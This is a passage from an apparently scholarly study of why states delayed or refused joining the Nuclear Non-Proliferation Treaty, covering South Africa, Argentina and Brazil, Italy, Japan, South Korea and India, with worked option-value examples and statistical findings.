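De Klerk took almost 22 months to join, mostly because he wanted to dismantle the weapons first. Officials also needed time to prepare a cover story. They expected inspectors to find traces of weapons-grade uranium even after three years of cleaning, so they advised admitting to the uranium but denying the weapons. By 1991 they also feared that the world would treat South Africa like Iraq if it admitted to the weapons.

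Van Wyk and Möser suggest that the government also held back to bargain, for instance over a full return to the IAEA, but the evidence for this is thin. Niel Barnard, then the intelligence chief, told Möser about a "wish list" for Western governments, but South Africa never conveyed it to the United States or Britain. Officials did widen their strategy to seek a nuclear-weapon-free zone in southern Africa, as Möser (2024) describes in *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991*.

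President George Bush lifted the main US sanctions on the day South Africa joined the treaty. But the law's five conditions for lifting them all concerned apartheid and political repression, so joining without reform would not have been enough.

### What inspectors could check

De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Until then the IAEA had concentrated on checking whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material. The country's first declaration listed a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and the inspectors did not ask what it had been for. South Africa had no duty to tell them, because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins.

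To check the uranium, inspectors compared what had gone into the pilot plant since the 1970s with what had come out. This was difficult because the operators had never accurately measured the plant's waste, which filled more than 270 cylinders. The waste contained far more uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, than the weapons-grade stock did, so a small error in estimating it could have hidden enough material for a weapon.

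After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons experts to its team. They visited the bomb factory, watched workers put the Kalahari test shafts out of use and audited transfers of uranium to and from the state arms company. They concluded that all the uranium supplied for the bombs was back in civilian hands and under inspection. But South Africa had destroyed the weapon blueprints, which limited what anyone could learn about the programme's history. In September 1993 the IAEA accepted South Africa's declaration as complete, but did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

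One drawback of joining late was that the IAEA had to reconstruct the plant's accounts years afterward. It would not have had to if South Africa had accepted inspection from the start.

### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

De Klerk stressed security, saying the bombs had lost their purpose because the Cubans were leaving and Soviet power was fading. A top-secret CIA report, *South Africa* (1993), repeated this explanation the day after his speech. The order of events supports only part of it. De Klerk later cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, but he had told his ministers of his plan about two months before it fell. The Angolan settlement came before his plan, but P. W. Botha stayed in office for almost eight months after the settlement without ending the programme, and South Africa built another warhead as late as 1989. Botha had a stroke in January 1989, though, so his inaction may reflect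 the lack of a functioning leader.

The wish to end South Africa's isolation explains more. The economy grew by about 1.6% a year between 1975 and 1991, while the population grew by 3%. But sanctions had been hurting for years, and de Klerk told his cabinet in December 1989 that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years. The main change was that he intended to end apartheid, which made joining the treaty more valuable because other governments would no longer have that separate reason to shun South Africa.

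*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* explains the disarmament mainly by the coming transfer of power. Ford (2014), who had dealt with the treaty as a diplomat, does the same in *Evaluating the NPT*. On this account, the white government destroyed the bombs so that the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party, would not inherit them. Atomic Energy Corporation officials wanted to join the treaty quickly in case the ANC took power, and Barnard later called that danger an important reason for dismantling. Stumpf said that de Klerk never mentioned this motive and merely wanted to avoid complicating the handover. But de Klerk had good reason not to mention it, so his silence is weak evidence against it. The transfer of power also best explains why the government hurried, since the bombs were less useful once the threat had weakened, but that alone created no deadline for destroying them.

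A government that expects to lose power also has less reason to wait. In the earlier example, the programme was worth 200 to a government if a threat appeared, which had a 40% chance. Suppose the government has only a 20% chance of still being in office then, and sees no value in weapons that its opponents control. The chance that it will want the programme falls to 8%. If the state would otherwise join next year whoever governs, joining now is worth 100 − 0.08 × 200 = 84, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.92 × 100 = 82.8. The government should therefore join now, especially if it fears what its opponents would do with the weapons.

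In 1970 South Africa's leaders could not have known that Cuban troops would arrive in Angola five years later, or that Cuba would agree in 1988 to withdraw them. Knowing this would have helped them judge the threat, but none of these accounts describes a government that stayed out of the treaty in 1970 to see whether a threat would appear. When one did, South Africa built the bomb, and it is hard to say what it gained. No foreign army invaded, but the Cuban force kept growing while South Africa left other countries unsure about its weapons. By 1989 the option had lost most of its value to the government.

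P. W. Botha's government would not have joined earlier. In September 1985, while sanctions were hurting South Africa, a cabinet committee reviewed the programme and decided to keep it. De Klerk might have joined sooner if he had come to power sooner, but the treaty's depositary governments told his officials in December 1989 that they could offer little while apartheid lasted.

### Argentina's objections

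Carasales (1999), in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*, insists that Argentina never had a weapons programme to give up, but Ford counts Argentina and Brazil among the countries that ended one. Carasales was an Argentine ambassador who had represented his country in disarmament talks, so he had a policy to defend, but he makes some concessions that weaken his case.

Argentina accepted inspection of plants it built with foreign help, but not of those it built alone. The most sensitive of the uninspected plants was an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. By the end of 1983 Argentina had mastered enrichment and could make its own reactor fuel.

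Argentina objected to the NPT as discriminatory and worried that inspectors would expose commercial secrets. Staying out also helped it bargain with suppliers. When a foreign government hesitated to sell it equipment, Argentina could offer to accept inspection of the purchase, or threaten to develop the equipment itself without inspection. Carasales says this often worked, but he could not identify particular sales.

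He also thinks Argentina probably wanted to remain free to respond if Brazil set off a nuclear explosion. This would help explain why Argentina defended a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for decades without any known plan to carry one out. It also makes Argentina a better fit for the option model than South Africa, because Argentina had identified an event that would make it want the bomb.

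### Committing in stages

Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate under military rule. They settled a dispute over the Paraná River in 1979, and their presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. The agreement produced little until civilians took office in Argentina in December 1983 and in Brazil in March 1985. *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales 1995) is the main source for the later steps in the table.

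| Date | Step | What Argentina gave up | What it gained from Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–88 | Joint declarations and presidential visits to enrichment plants | Some secrecy | A look at Brazil's plant, without inspection |
| July 1991 | Treaty banning all nuclear explosions and creating a joint inspection agency | The right to match a Brazilian explosion | The same promise, with joint inspection |
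| December 1991 | Full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force from 1994 | Freedom from international inspection | International inspection of Brazil |
| January 1994 | Ratification of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America | Little more | Brazil's full membership four months later |
| February 1995 | Accession to the NPT | Little more | Nothing new |

Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil started with visits rather than inspections, partly because neither country would accept inspectors from its old rival alone. Each government also told the other about its success with enrichment before announcing it publicly. By 1990 this was not enough, because some people in each country still suspected the other of hiding projects, and other governments had no way to check.

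The next presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, therefore set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), a joint body with its own inspectors. Outsiders could still suspect the two countries of covering for each other, so the presidents brought in the IAEA as well.

The visits were a low-risk, reversible way to learn, like the partial commitments discussed earlier. The later steps were harder to reverse, but they were less risky for Argentina because Brazil took them too. Argentina wanted the freedom to build a bomb mainly in case Brazil built one, so it lost much less by giving up that freedom when Brazil did the same.

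Most of what Argentina learned about Brazil came from these exchanges. It had learned much less by staying out of the NPT during the 1970s. Argentina did not need to stay outside the treaty to find out what Brazil was doing, because both countries could have joined in 1970 and let the IAEA inspect them, though their rivalry made that unlikely.

### The last step to the NPT

Civilian rule alone did not bring Argentina into the NPT. Alfonsín's foreign minister criticised the treaty in 1984, and his party still opposed accession ten years later. In July 1994, Menem asked Congress to approve accession, and Congress did so that December. Argentina told the United Nations that accession completed a process begun more than a decade earlier.

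Carasales lists nine reasons for the policy change, including economic trouble, the consequences of resisting foreign pressure and the end of the race with Brazil. He thinks the most important was Menem's decision to align Argentina with the United States. Menem sent a ship to the Gulf War and changed how Argentina voted at the United Nations. After that, he could hardly keep rejecting a treaty that mattered so much to the United States. The treaty had also become harder to ignore as more countries joined. In his *Statement on Argentina's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), US President Bill Clinton counted 170 other parties.

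By 1995 Argentina knew that Brazil would accept inspection, which it could not have known in 1970. Argentina also knew how to enrich uranium and could keep doing so under inspection. It had kept the option of building a bomb for more than twenty years, and Brazil never gave it a reason to build one. The option lost most of its value when Brazil agreed to inspection in 1991, so the accession date makes Argentina's delay look longer than it was.

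Some Argentines saw value in the option to build nuclear weapons. Carasales commissioned a 1996 poll of more than 1,000 people in and around Buenos Aires, in which 38% thought the country should have kept that option and 40% supported giving it up.

Brazil accepted the same inspections as Argentina, but its officials thought they had already promised more than the NPT required, so joining would add nothing. Argentina thought that, for the same reason, joining would be little extra burden. Silva and Mallmann (2019) note that the United States kept pressing both countries to join the NPT despite the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Brazil joined in 1998, three years after Argentina. Since the two countries had much the same information about each other, politics better explains the delay. Brazil had an active lobby against the non-proliferation agreements, and its armed forces had run their own nuclear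 programmes, which Carasales says Argentina's never did.

### New leaders or new information?

Ford argues that changes of regime and reduced threats drove these decisions, and that joining the NPT mainly confirmed choices governments had already made. The dates fit this only loosely. Argentina joined eleven years after its return to civilian rule. South Africa joined almost three years before its first democratic election, under the party that had built the bombs. A change of leader fits better, at least for South Africa, where de Klerk set out to join as soon as he took office. Argentina joined more than five years after Menem took office.

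Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, describes a related argument by the political scientist Etel Solingen that governments are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons when their supporters favour foreign trade and investment. This fits Menem's turn towards the United States and de Klerk's wish to end sanctions. Both leaders had different goals from their predecessors.

Alfonsín's record is the best evidence that learning about Brazil was not enough to bring Argentina into the NPT. By 1988 he had met Sarney repeatedly and they had exchanged visits to sensitive nuclear plants, yet he did not change Argentina's position on the treaty. If lack of information about Brazil had been the only obstacle, his government should at least have begun to reconsider.

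But new information still mattered because it made the decision easier to defend. Carasales thinks no Argentine government could have changed its nuclear policy so much without first settling matters with Brazil. De Klerk said the improved security situation left possible opponents of dismantling the bombs with no arguments for keeping them.

Governments that wait for decades leave the choice to successors who may want something else. P. W. Botha kept South Africa's bombs, and de Klerk ordered their destruction within a year of Botha leaving office. This is a problem for the option view, which usually assumes that the decision-maker who waits is the one who later chooses, with the same aims.

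## What made Italy, Japan and South Korea ratify, and what the statistics show

Italy, Japan and South Korea had all signed the NPT by February 1970, but each took more than six years after signing to ratify it. South Korea and Italy ratified within ten days of each other in spring 1975, and Japan followed in June 1976. Unlike South Africa, none had a new leader who took office determined to join.

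The most important event shortly before Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the treaty was India's test of a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, which India called a peaceful explosion. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified telegrams and minutes to trace how the test led to the three ratifications. The test seems an unlikely reason to join, since it showed that the treaty had not stopped another country from learning to build a bomb.

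### India's test first helped the treaty's opponents

Italy could have ratified from 1973, when Euratom and the IAEA settled their joint inspection agreement. India's nuclear test set off a long argument in parliament and the press. Roberto Gaja, the most senior official in the foreign ministry, and the nuclear expert Achille Albonetti wrote articles, and one contributor to a collection of essays called for an Italian bomb. Roberto Ducci, the ministry's political director, said the test had complicated the plan to submit the treaty to parliament. German diplomats saw the first hint that Italy might try to avoid a vote altogether.

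Japanese Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly in June 1974 that ratification was "under serious reconsideration". Yoshiro Kawashima, director of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center, said that two months earlier nobody in politics or government would have openly argued for keeping the option of a bomb, but that this had since become common on the right of the governing party.

Staying out also seemed to have few consequences at that point. In June 1974 the United States announced plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Japanese opponents of the treaty immediately cited the sales as evidence that Japan didn't need to join to get fuel. In May, Ducci had said he had seen no sign that delay would affect American deliveries to Italy.

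### Canada's condition and America's hints

India had made the plutonium for its device in a reactor that Canada supplied. The Canadian government reviewed its export policy, announced stricter rules in December 1974, and soon refused new nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the NPT.

In February 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered officials not to press other countries to join. Five days after the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state and national security adviser, ordered a review of that policy. At a meeting on 8 August, Fred Ikle, who ran the US arms control agency, suggested concentrating on Japan and Italy because they were "close to a decision". The idea was that linking nuclear supplies to membership might persuade them to ratify. Kissinger doubted that anything the United States did would make other countries ratify.

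Italy was vulnerable to pressure because the 1973 oil embargo had pushed it towards nuclear power, and its state electricity company wanted American help to finance four new plants. In January 1975 Ikle warned Eric Da Rin, an Italian diplomat, that Congress might damage cooperation and credits if Italy didn't ratify. Da Rin complained that everyone was pressuring the Italians. Canada was blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome that March. His hosts asked for a uranium supply agreement, and the Canadians promised only to consider it seriously once Italy had ratified.

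Italian officials also looked for a way to get fuel without joining the NPT. The Euratom inspection agreement applied to a state only while it belonged to the treaty, so they asked for a waiver of that condition. With a waiver, Italy would have had the inspections its suppliers required while staying outside the treaty. The Americans and Europeans recognized this and told Italy that the agreement wouldn't take effect until every state concerned had joined the NPT.

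The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy ratified on 2 May. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". Foreign Minister Mariano Rumor also linked the decision to long-term fuel supplies. Gaja and Ducci never changed their minds, but the US ambassador, John Volpe, thought the pressure had worked by making their political superiors notice a question previously left to officials.

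Moro's explanation is good evidence because he gave it to his own ambassador and had little to gain by misleading him. Still, a politician may find it convenient to blame foreigners for a decision that many people at home dislike. The treaty's first review conference, in May 1975, may also have influenced exactly when Italy ratified, but it does not by itself explain why Italy stopped looking for a way out, as fuel supply does.

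### Kissinger reverses his advice to Japan

Japan had been delaying ratification with secret American encouragement. On 7 January 1972, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked Nixon whether Japan should ratify. Nixon replied that Japan might "take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and then asked Sato to forget the remark. He apparently wanted China to worry that Japan might build a bomb. Kissinger privately confirmed this advice to Sato in June 1972 and February 1973, while the State Department pressed him to support the treaty in public.

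News of the advice spread among senior Japanese politicians. In September 1974 Masahiro Nishibori, Japan's disarmament ambassador, told American officials that the treaty's few opponents in the governing party argued mainly that the United States didn't want Japan to ratify it. He thought a private word from the new president, Gerald Ford, would settle the matter.

In his briefing notes for Ford's visit to Tokyo that November, Kissinger advised him to welcome Japan's intention to ratify. On 24 February 1975, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll formally told Japan's ambassador that the United States wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible. Much of the American diplomacy in Japan was therefore an effort to reverse the effects of earlier American policy there.

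The United States also dealt with the argument about Egypt and Israel. After criticism in Congress, it demanded full-scope safeguards as a condition of both sales, and Israel backed away from its deal. Kissinger told the Japanese government in September 1975 that ratification would simplify American nuclear exports to Japan. Two months later the main nuclear suppliers met in London, and a Japanese trade official said industry was "alarmed" by how strict the rules for non-members had become. During the parliamentary debates on ratification, a government representative warned that the nuclear power industry would suffer if Japan stayed out.

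Japan ratified on 8 June 1976, more than fifteen months after Ingersoll's message. Pressure strengthened the supporters of ratification, but it explains the date less well than it does for Italy or South Korea.

### South Korea wanted reactors

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, had been taking steps towards nuclear weapons since 1970, as the United States withdrew from Vietnam. By late 1973 his government had a $2 billion plan to develop the ability to build them within ten years. The American ambassador to the IAEA wrote that South Korean diplomats had previously met any mention of the NPT with "little more than blank stare". O'Mahoney found no evidence that the Indian test affected South Korean attitudes to the treaty.

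The order of events suggests that Canada, rather than the US Congress, got South Korea to ratify. Many scholars credit Congress because a senator moved to defer a loan for a South Korean reactor shortly before the ratification.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 1974 | Canada's cabinet makes ratification a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor |
| 6 January 1975 | Canada's foreign minister puts the condition in a letter to his South Korean counterpart |
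| Mid-January | South Korean diplomats suddenly ask the IAEA about NPT inspections |
| 23 January | South Korean ministers agree to recommend ratification |
| 26 February | A Canadian diplomat says he has official word that Park has decided to ratify |
| 7 March | Park formally approves; Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduces the loan resolution |
| 23 April | South Korea ratifies |

In late January an American official told a Canadian diplomat that the United States had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with South Korea, but the South Korean government reportedly believed that American worries had prompted the Canadian letter. American power may therefore have made Canada's demand more persuasive.

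### The same news raised the wish to wait and the price of waiting

India's test made the treaty look weaker, which strengthened the argument for keeping a nuclear option, but it also made suppliers willing to punish states that stayed out. In the earlier worked example, the state had a 40% chance of facing a threat and gained 34 by waiting a year. Suppose a neighbour's test raises that chance to 45%. The value of joining now falls from 20 to 10, and waiting is worth 49.5, so the gain from waiting rises to 39.5. If suppliers then threaten to withhold fuel, and a year without it reduces the value of waiting by 40, waiting is worth only 9.5 and the state should join at once.

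It does so even though membership is worth less to it than before the test. From the dates alone, a reader might conclude that the test had convinced the state of the treaty's value.

Italian officials did learn something useful while they waited. In May 1974 Ducci doubted that delay would affect fuel supplies, but by the following March the Canadians had shown that it would. The government decided to ratify within weeks, as it should have if it was waiting for an answer. But Italy had learned about the consequences of further delay, which it would not have needed to know if it had already joined.

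The three countries gained little from suppliers in return for ratifying. South Korea could continue with purchases it was already negotiating, and Canada promised to consider Italy's request. China and India, by contrast, obtained a new fund before they joined the Montreal Protocol.

Japan also faced a risk that the simple option model leaves out. A government that waits may lose the domestic support it needs to ratify, even if the treaty stays open indefinitely, as the NPT would. In early 1975 Nishibori said it was a "foregone conclusion" that Japan would never ratify if it didn't do so then.

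### How much of the delay was procedure

About four of the six years between Italy's signature and ratification passed before Euratom and the IAEA reached their agreement in 1973. That wait was partly about substance, because the talks settled how inspections would work, which gave industrial countries something to bargain over. But Italy had a practical reason to wait for the agreement, so those years are poor evidence that it was keeping open the option of a bomb. The two years between the agreement and ratification are much better evidence of reluctance.

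Ratification dates can be misleading, as West Germany and the Netherlands show. Their parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test, but they ratified on the same day as Italy. The inspection agreement needed all the Euratom states concerned to take part, so the two governments probably spent the last year waiting for Italy. American planning papers from 1974 mention them only as partners in persuading Italy, although some historians credit American pressure for their ratification.

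Prime Minister Sato of Japan told Nixon in 1972 that a fairly technical question about inspections was the only thing holding up ratification. Japan's talks with the IAEA continued while the United States was pressing it to ratify, and its parliament discussed the treaty in May 1975 and March 1976. Procedure and reluctance overlapped for much of this time, so it is difficult to say how many months of the delay each caused.

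South Korea ratified only eight weeks after Park's reported decision to do so. Park's government faced less parliamentary resistance than a democracy would, so eight weeks isn't typical of other countries. But because ratification was so quick, procedure can explain very little of South Korea's delay of nearly seven years.

### Which states joined sooner

Three cases can't show what usually leads a state to join. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) sorts the existing explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. Herzog thinks researchers still need to establish which explanation holds up best.

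In their 2004 study of when and why countries joined, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar looked at how external threats interact with a defence pact, and how industrial development interacts with energy needs, according to O'Mahoney. Both combinations apply to Japan. They matter because a threatened state may have less need for a bomb if an ally protects it, and an industrial state may be able to build a bomb but also depend on imported nuclear fuel.

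Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, estimates the effects of many of the same influences. The main model covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, and excludes the five nuclear-weapon states. It is a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. It estimates how each characteristic changes the rate at which countries still outside the treaty join.

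| Characteristic | Change in the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower, outside the Rio Pact | 71% higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas | 57% lower |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | 35% lower |
| Population one standard deviation above average | 23% lower |
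| US aid per person one standard deviation above average | 4% higher |
| The years 1991–2002 | 131% higher |
| The years 1977–91 (in a separate version of the model) | 50% lower |

If a country without a rival had a 20% chance of joining each year, it would wait five years on average. An enduring rivalry would lower the yearly chance to about 12% and raise the average wait to about eight and a half years. For a country with both a rival and a superpower's guarantee, such as South Korea, the guarantee would almost exactly offset the effect of the rivalry.

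These results fit a simple theory. In Verdier's model, a state compares what it would lose if only its rival had the bomb, z, with the cost of building its own, c. It joins if the reward for membership, a, and the penalty for staying out, d, are together large enough:

a + d ≥ z − c

If z is 10 and c is 4, rewards and penalties (d) must add up to at least 6. A state with a lower threshold may join for the treaty's own benefits, while one with a higher threshold may need a separate offer or threat. Some states would need more than the superpowers are willing to provide, so the superpowers leave them out and may punish them. Italy and Japan look like intermediate cases, in which a larger d was enough to get them to join.

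A defence guarantee gives an ally more leverage over the state it protects, but it also reduces that state's need for a bomb. Either effect would make the state join sooner, so the estimate for defence guarantees doesn't show that pressure worked. Verdier has no ready explanation for the Rio Pact result, but one possibility is that the Treaty of Tlatelolco made the NPT less necessary in Latin America.

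The estimates for particular periods deserve more caution. A Cox model compares countries that have waited for the same length of time. All the countries that could join in 1968 reached their tenth year of waiting together, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the period from the effect of the wait. The period estimates therefore come largely from countries that became independent later. This matters especially for the 1990s, when many of the new members were newly independent.

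### Pressure or confidence?

Many accounts give the United States much of the credit for the NPT's growth. Bell (2023), for example, stresses that the United States could change what other governments stood to gain or lose because of its military and economic power and its strength in civil nuclear energy. In *Membership*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) disagrees, arguing that American pressure can't easily explain how the pattern of joining changed over time, and that states joined when they thought the treaty was working.

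On this view, a government will give up nuclear weapons only if it expects others to do the same. It judges this by how many states have joined, how strict inspections are, whether anyone punishes violators, and whether members have cooperated in the past. Kaplow examines the decisions of Australia and Switzerland and tests the argument on membership data. In a related conference paper, Kaplow (2014) found that the treaty's track record also affected whether members complied with it.

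If Kaplow is right, stricter inspection can attract members to a treaty, because each can be more certain that the others are keeping their promises. Korula, by contrast, repeats the usual advice that a treaty should not be so strict that states refuse to ratify it.

Confidence in the treaty does not easily explain the ratifications of 1975 and 1976. A CIA estimate a few months after India's nuclear test found that this confidence was falling, and many Italian and Japanese officials agreed. Italy and South Korea joined anyway, when suppliers made them choose between staying out and keeping their supplies. Japan's case is more mixed, because tighter export rules both threatened its fuel supply and reassured its officials that the system was not breaking down.

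Pressure can't explain why so many states joined without any special threat or offer. Verdier thinks that Argentina, Chile, Brazil and several African countries received no incentives in the 1990s beyond those that came with the treaty. The Argentine case is less clear, since the United States did press Argentina to join. But most small states were never worth a separate campaign. Confidence probably mattered more for states with little to give up, and pressure mattered more for capable states that were hesitating.

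The drop in accessions between 1977 and 1991 doesn't settle the dispute, because both accounts predict it. Verdier attributes the drop to weaker sanctions against outsiders and weaker monitoring of members, after the main suppliers stopped cooperating. Weaker sanctions would reduce the pressure to join, and weaker monitoring would reduce confidence. Both accounts also predict the recovery in the 1990s, when suppliers tightened their rules and the IAEA improved its inspections.

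Verdier's model also doesn't support the idea that states join because many others have, since total membership had no noticeable effect or a slightly negative one. This estimate seems to count against Kaplow, but it has the same weakness as the estimates for whole periods, because total membership is the same for every country in a given year.

Successful pressure is also hard to detect in data. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that NPT members were no more likely than other states to receive civil nuclear technology, and in some respects less likely. This doesn't necessarily mean that suppliers didn't care about membership. O'Mahoney points out that suppliers never had to carry out their threats against Italy, Japan or South Korea because all three gave in, so a dataset would show no cutoff of supplies to them.

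Ikle's plan to press countries that were already close to ratifying creates a bias in the opposite direction, because some of them would have joined anyway. A study that compared them with countries nobody pressed would exaggerate the effect of pressure. Records of what officials said and when are therefore better evidence on this question than a simple correlation.

### Did members want the bomb in the first place?

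Some scholars think the NPT mainly attracts states that never planned to build nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out their argument that the treaty is a result of restraint and doesn't cause it. The reply is that inspections reveal secret work and deter governments from starting it.

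Selection could make a useless treaty look effective. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no interest in the bomb, and all of them join. The other 20 each have a 10% chance of pursuing it in any year, and half of them join. The treaty changes nobody's behaviour. Even so, the yearly rate of pursuit is 10% among non-members and only 1.1% among members, because most members were never interested.

Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they matched members with non-members that looked similar in a given year, including in their estimated probability of having ratified. They found that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, compared with 1.14% for members. If each year were independent, about half of the non-members would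 pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with 11% of members.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked treaty membership to less proliferation, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Matching provides stronger evidence than a plain comparison, but it accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has reason to hide its intentions. Secrecy also makes the start and end dates of weapons programmes uncertain. With so few programmes in the data, reclassifying a handful can change the results.

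CSIS therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term economists use when even plentiful data couldn't isolate a cause. No researcher can assign membership at random or observe the same world without the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, so it seems reasonable to think the treaty restrained some members, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

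Selection is at least as serious a problem in measuring the value of waiting. Early joiners often had less to give up, so even if they did well, a late joiner might not have done equally well by joining early. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison doesn't solve this problem, because they studied the effect of membership, not of joining sooner.

South Korea joined the treaty to get reactors while its government still wanted a bomb, so it is a counterexample to the claim that the treaty attracts only states without nuclear ambitions. Its weapons programme continued until December 1976. It had planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for weapons, but the United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and by promising to keep its forces in South Korea.

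## What India gained and lost by staying out

India is the main example of a state whose delay became permanent. It had not exploded a nuclear device by the treaty's cut-off date, 1 January 1967, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its tests in 1974 and 1998 did not change that, and to join it would have to give up its arsenal.

### How the cut-off date became a trap

Suppose an arsenal is worth 150 to a state and costs 100 to build, while treaty membership is worth 80. Before work begins, the freedom to build is worth 150 − 100 = 50, so the state does better to join. As work continues, the freedom to finish becomes more valuable because only the remaining cost counts. The state can't recover what it has already spent, whether or not it joins.

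| Stage of the programme | Cost still to come | Value of staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not begun | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Half finished | 50 | 100 | −20 |
| Finished | 0 | 150 | −70 |
| Finished, and suppliers also trade with non-members | 0 | 200 | −120 |

The state has the same preferences in every row, but it would join at the start and refuse halfway through building its arsenal. To change its mind, other governments would have to offer at least 20 at the halfway point and 70 once the arsenal was finished. In the last row, suppliers let the state buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty, which gives it 50 of the 80 that membership was worth. Other governments would then have to offer at least 120.

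A state can escape if its leaders come to value the weapons less, as de Klerk did in South Africa, but no Indian government has done so.

### The search for a guarantee

China beat India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Chakma, in *India's Nuclearisation Process*, traces India's path to the bomb to that test. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, had been fairly cautious until then. According to the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves*, he wrote in April 1964 that nobody had sent the prime minister a paper proposing that India make atomic weapons. But he also wanted India to be able to explode a device within a few months of a Chinese test. He thought India might need a small deterrent if China began regular production.

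A guarantee from a nuclear power would have been cheaper protection. IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from a New Delhi defence institute, describes how L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, visited the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain in April 1967 to seek one. The three governments preferred to offer assurances through the UN Security Council, and only to states that joined the treaty.

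In 1967 no country wanted India's accession enough to make the concessions needed to secure it. The United States might have done more, but *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* argues that President Lyndon Johnson's administration wanted to stop India from building a bomb but wouldn't take the steps needed. South Asia had become a lower priority, and American officials believed India would go nuclear eventually anyway.

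### The refusal of 1968

*Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret paper from April 1968, shows how Indian officials thought about the treaty in private. It lists India's public objections, which were that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep building weapons, did little for disarmament, hampered peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspection only on states without the bomb.

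Husain, who had represented India in the disarmament talks, didn't believe all of this. He called the first objection "purely tactical", since most countries understood that the treaty was about the spread of weapons to new states. India also claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, but he thought the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable".

He advised the government not to propose amendments, because that might imply that India would sign if it got them. He also advised it to mention the Chinese threat without overplaying it. Too much talk of China might lead the nuclear powers to offer better assurances, which would remove India's stated reason for refusing, and might also strengthen the demand at home for a bomb. A week later a committee of senior officials decided that India should vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then say the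 clauses didn't go far enough.

A government holding out for better terms would have done the opposite. IDSA concludes that India had decided to refuse before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft in March 1968, and wanted to keep the weapons option open. The papers support this for the spring of 1968. Jha's mission a year earlier looks more like bargaining, so perhaps India asked for a guarantee, failed to get one and stopped asking.

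The note did leave room for a change of mind. It included a request that the Department of Atomic Energy consider how to improve the treaty's rules on peaceful energy in case India had to sign "at some future uncertain date". But it specified no fact or event that would lead India to sign. By the test suggested earlier, India was refusing to join rather than waiting for information.

Husain also didn't want to offend France, which might give India nuclear help because the treaty didn't bind France. Other holdouts were useful to India for a time, and it bought heavy water from China, but such help shrank once France and China had decided to join.

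### The tests and the suppliers' response

India described its first nuclear test, in May 1974, as peaceful. But according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the test broke India's promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes. Both countries cut back their exports, and the test helped push several other states to ratify the treaty.

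The United States also brought the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

The group's 1992 rule required full-scope safeguards in any non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to buy from its members, which ended most of their nuclear trade with India. India still counted as such a state despite its test, and it could not meet the condition without opening its weapons plants to inspection. The treaty's cut-off date therefore kept India from joining as a nuclear power and later excluded it from most nuclear trade under the rules for non-nuclear states.

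India did not test again for 24 years. In 1995, Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao ordered a test but dropped the plan after American satellites spotted the preparations and President Clinton objected (Parekh, 2026, *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*). That same year, the NPT's parties made the treaty permanent, so India could no longer hope that it would expire and be replaced by one with a later cut-off date.

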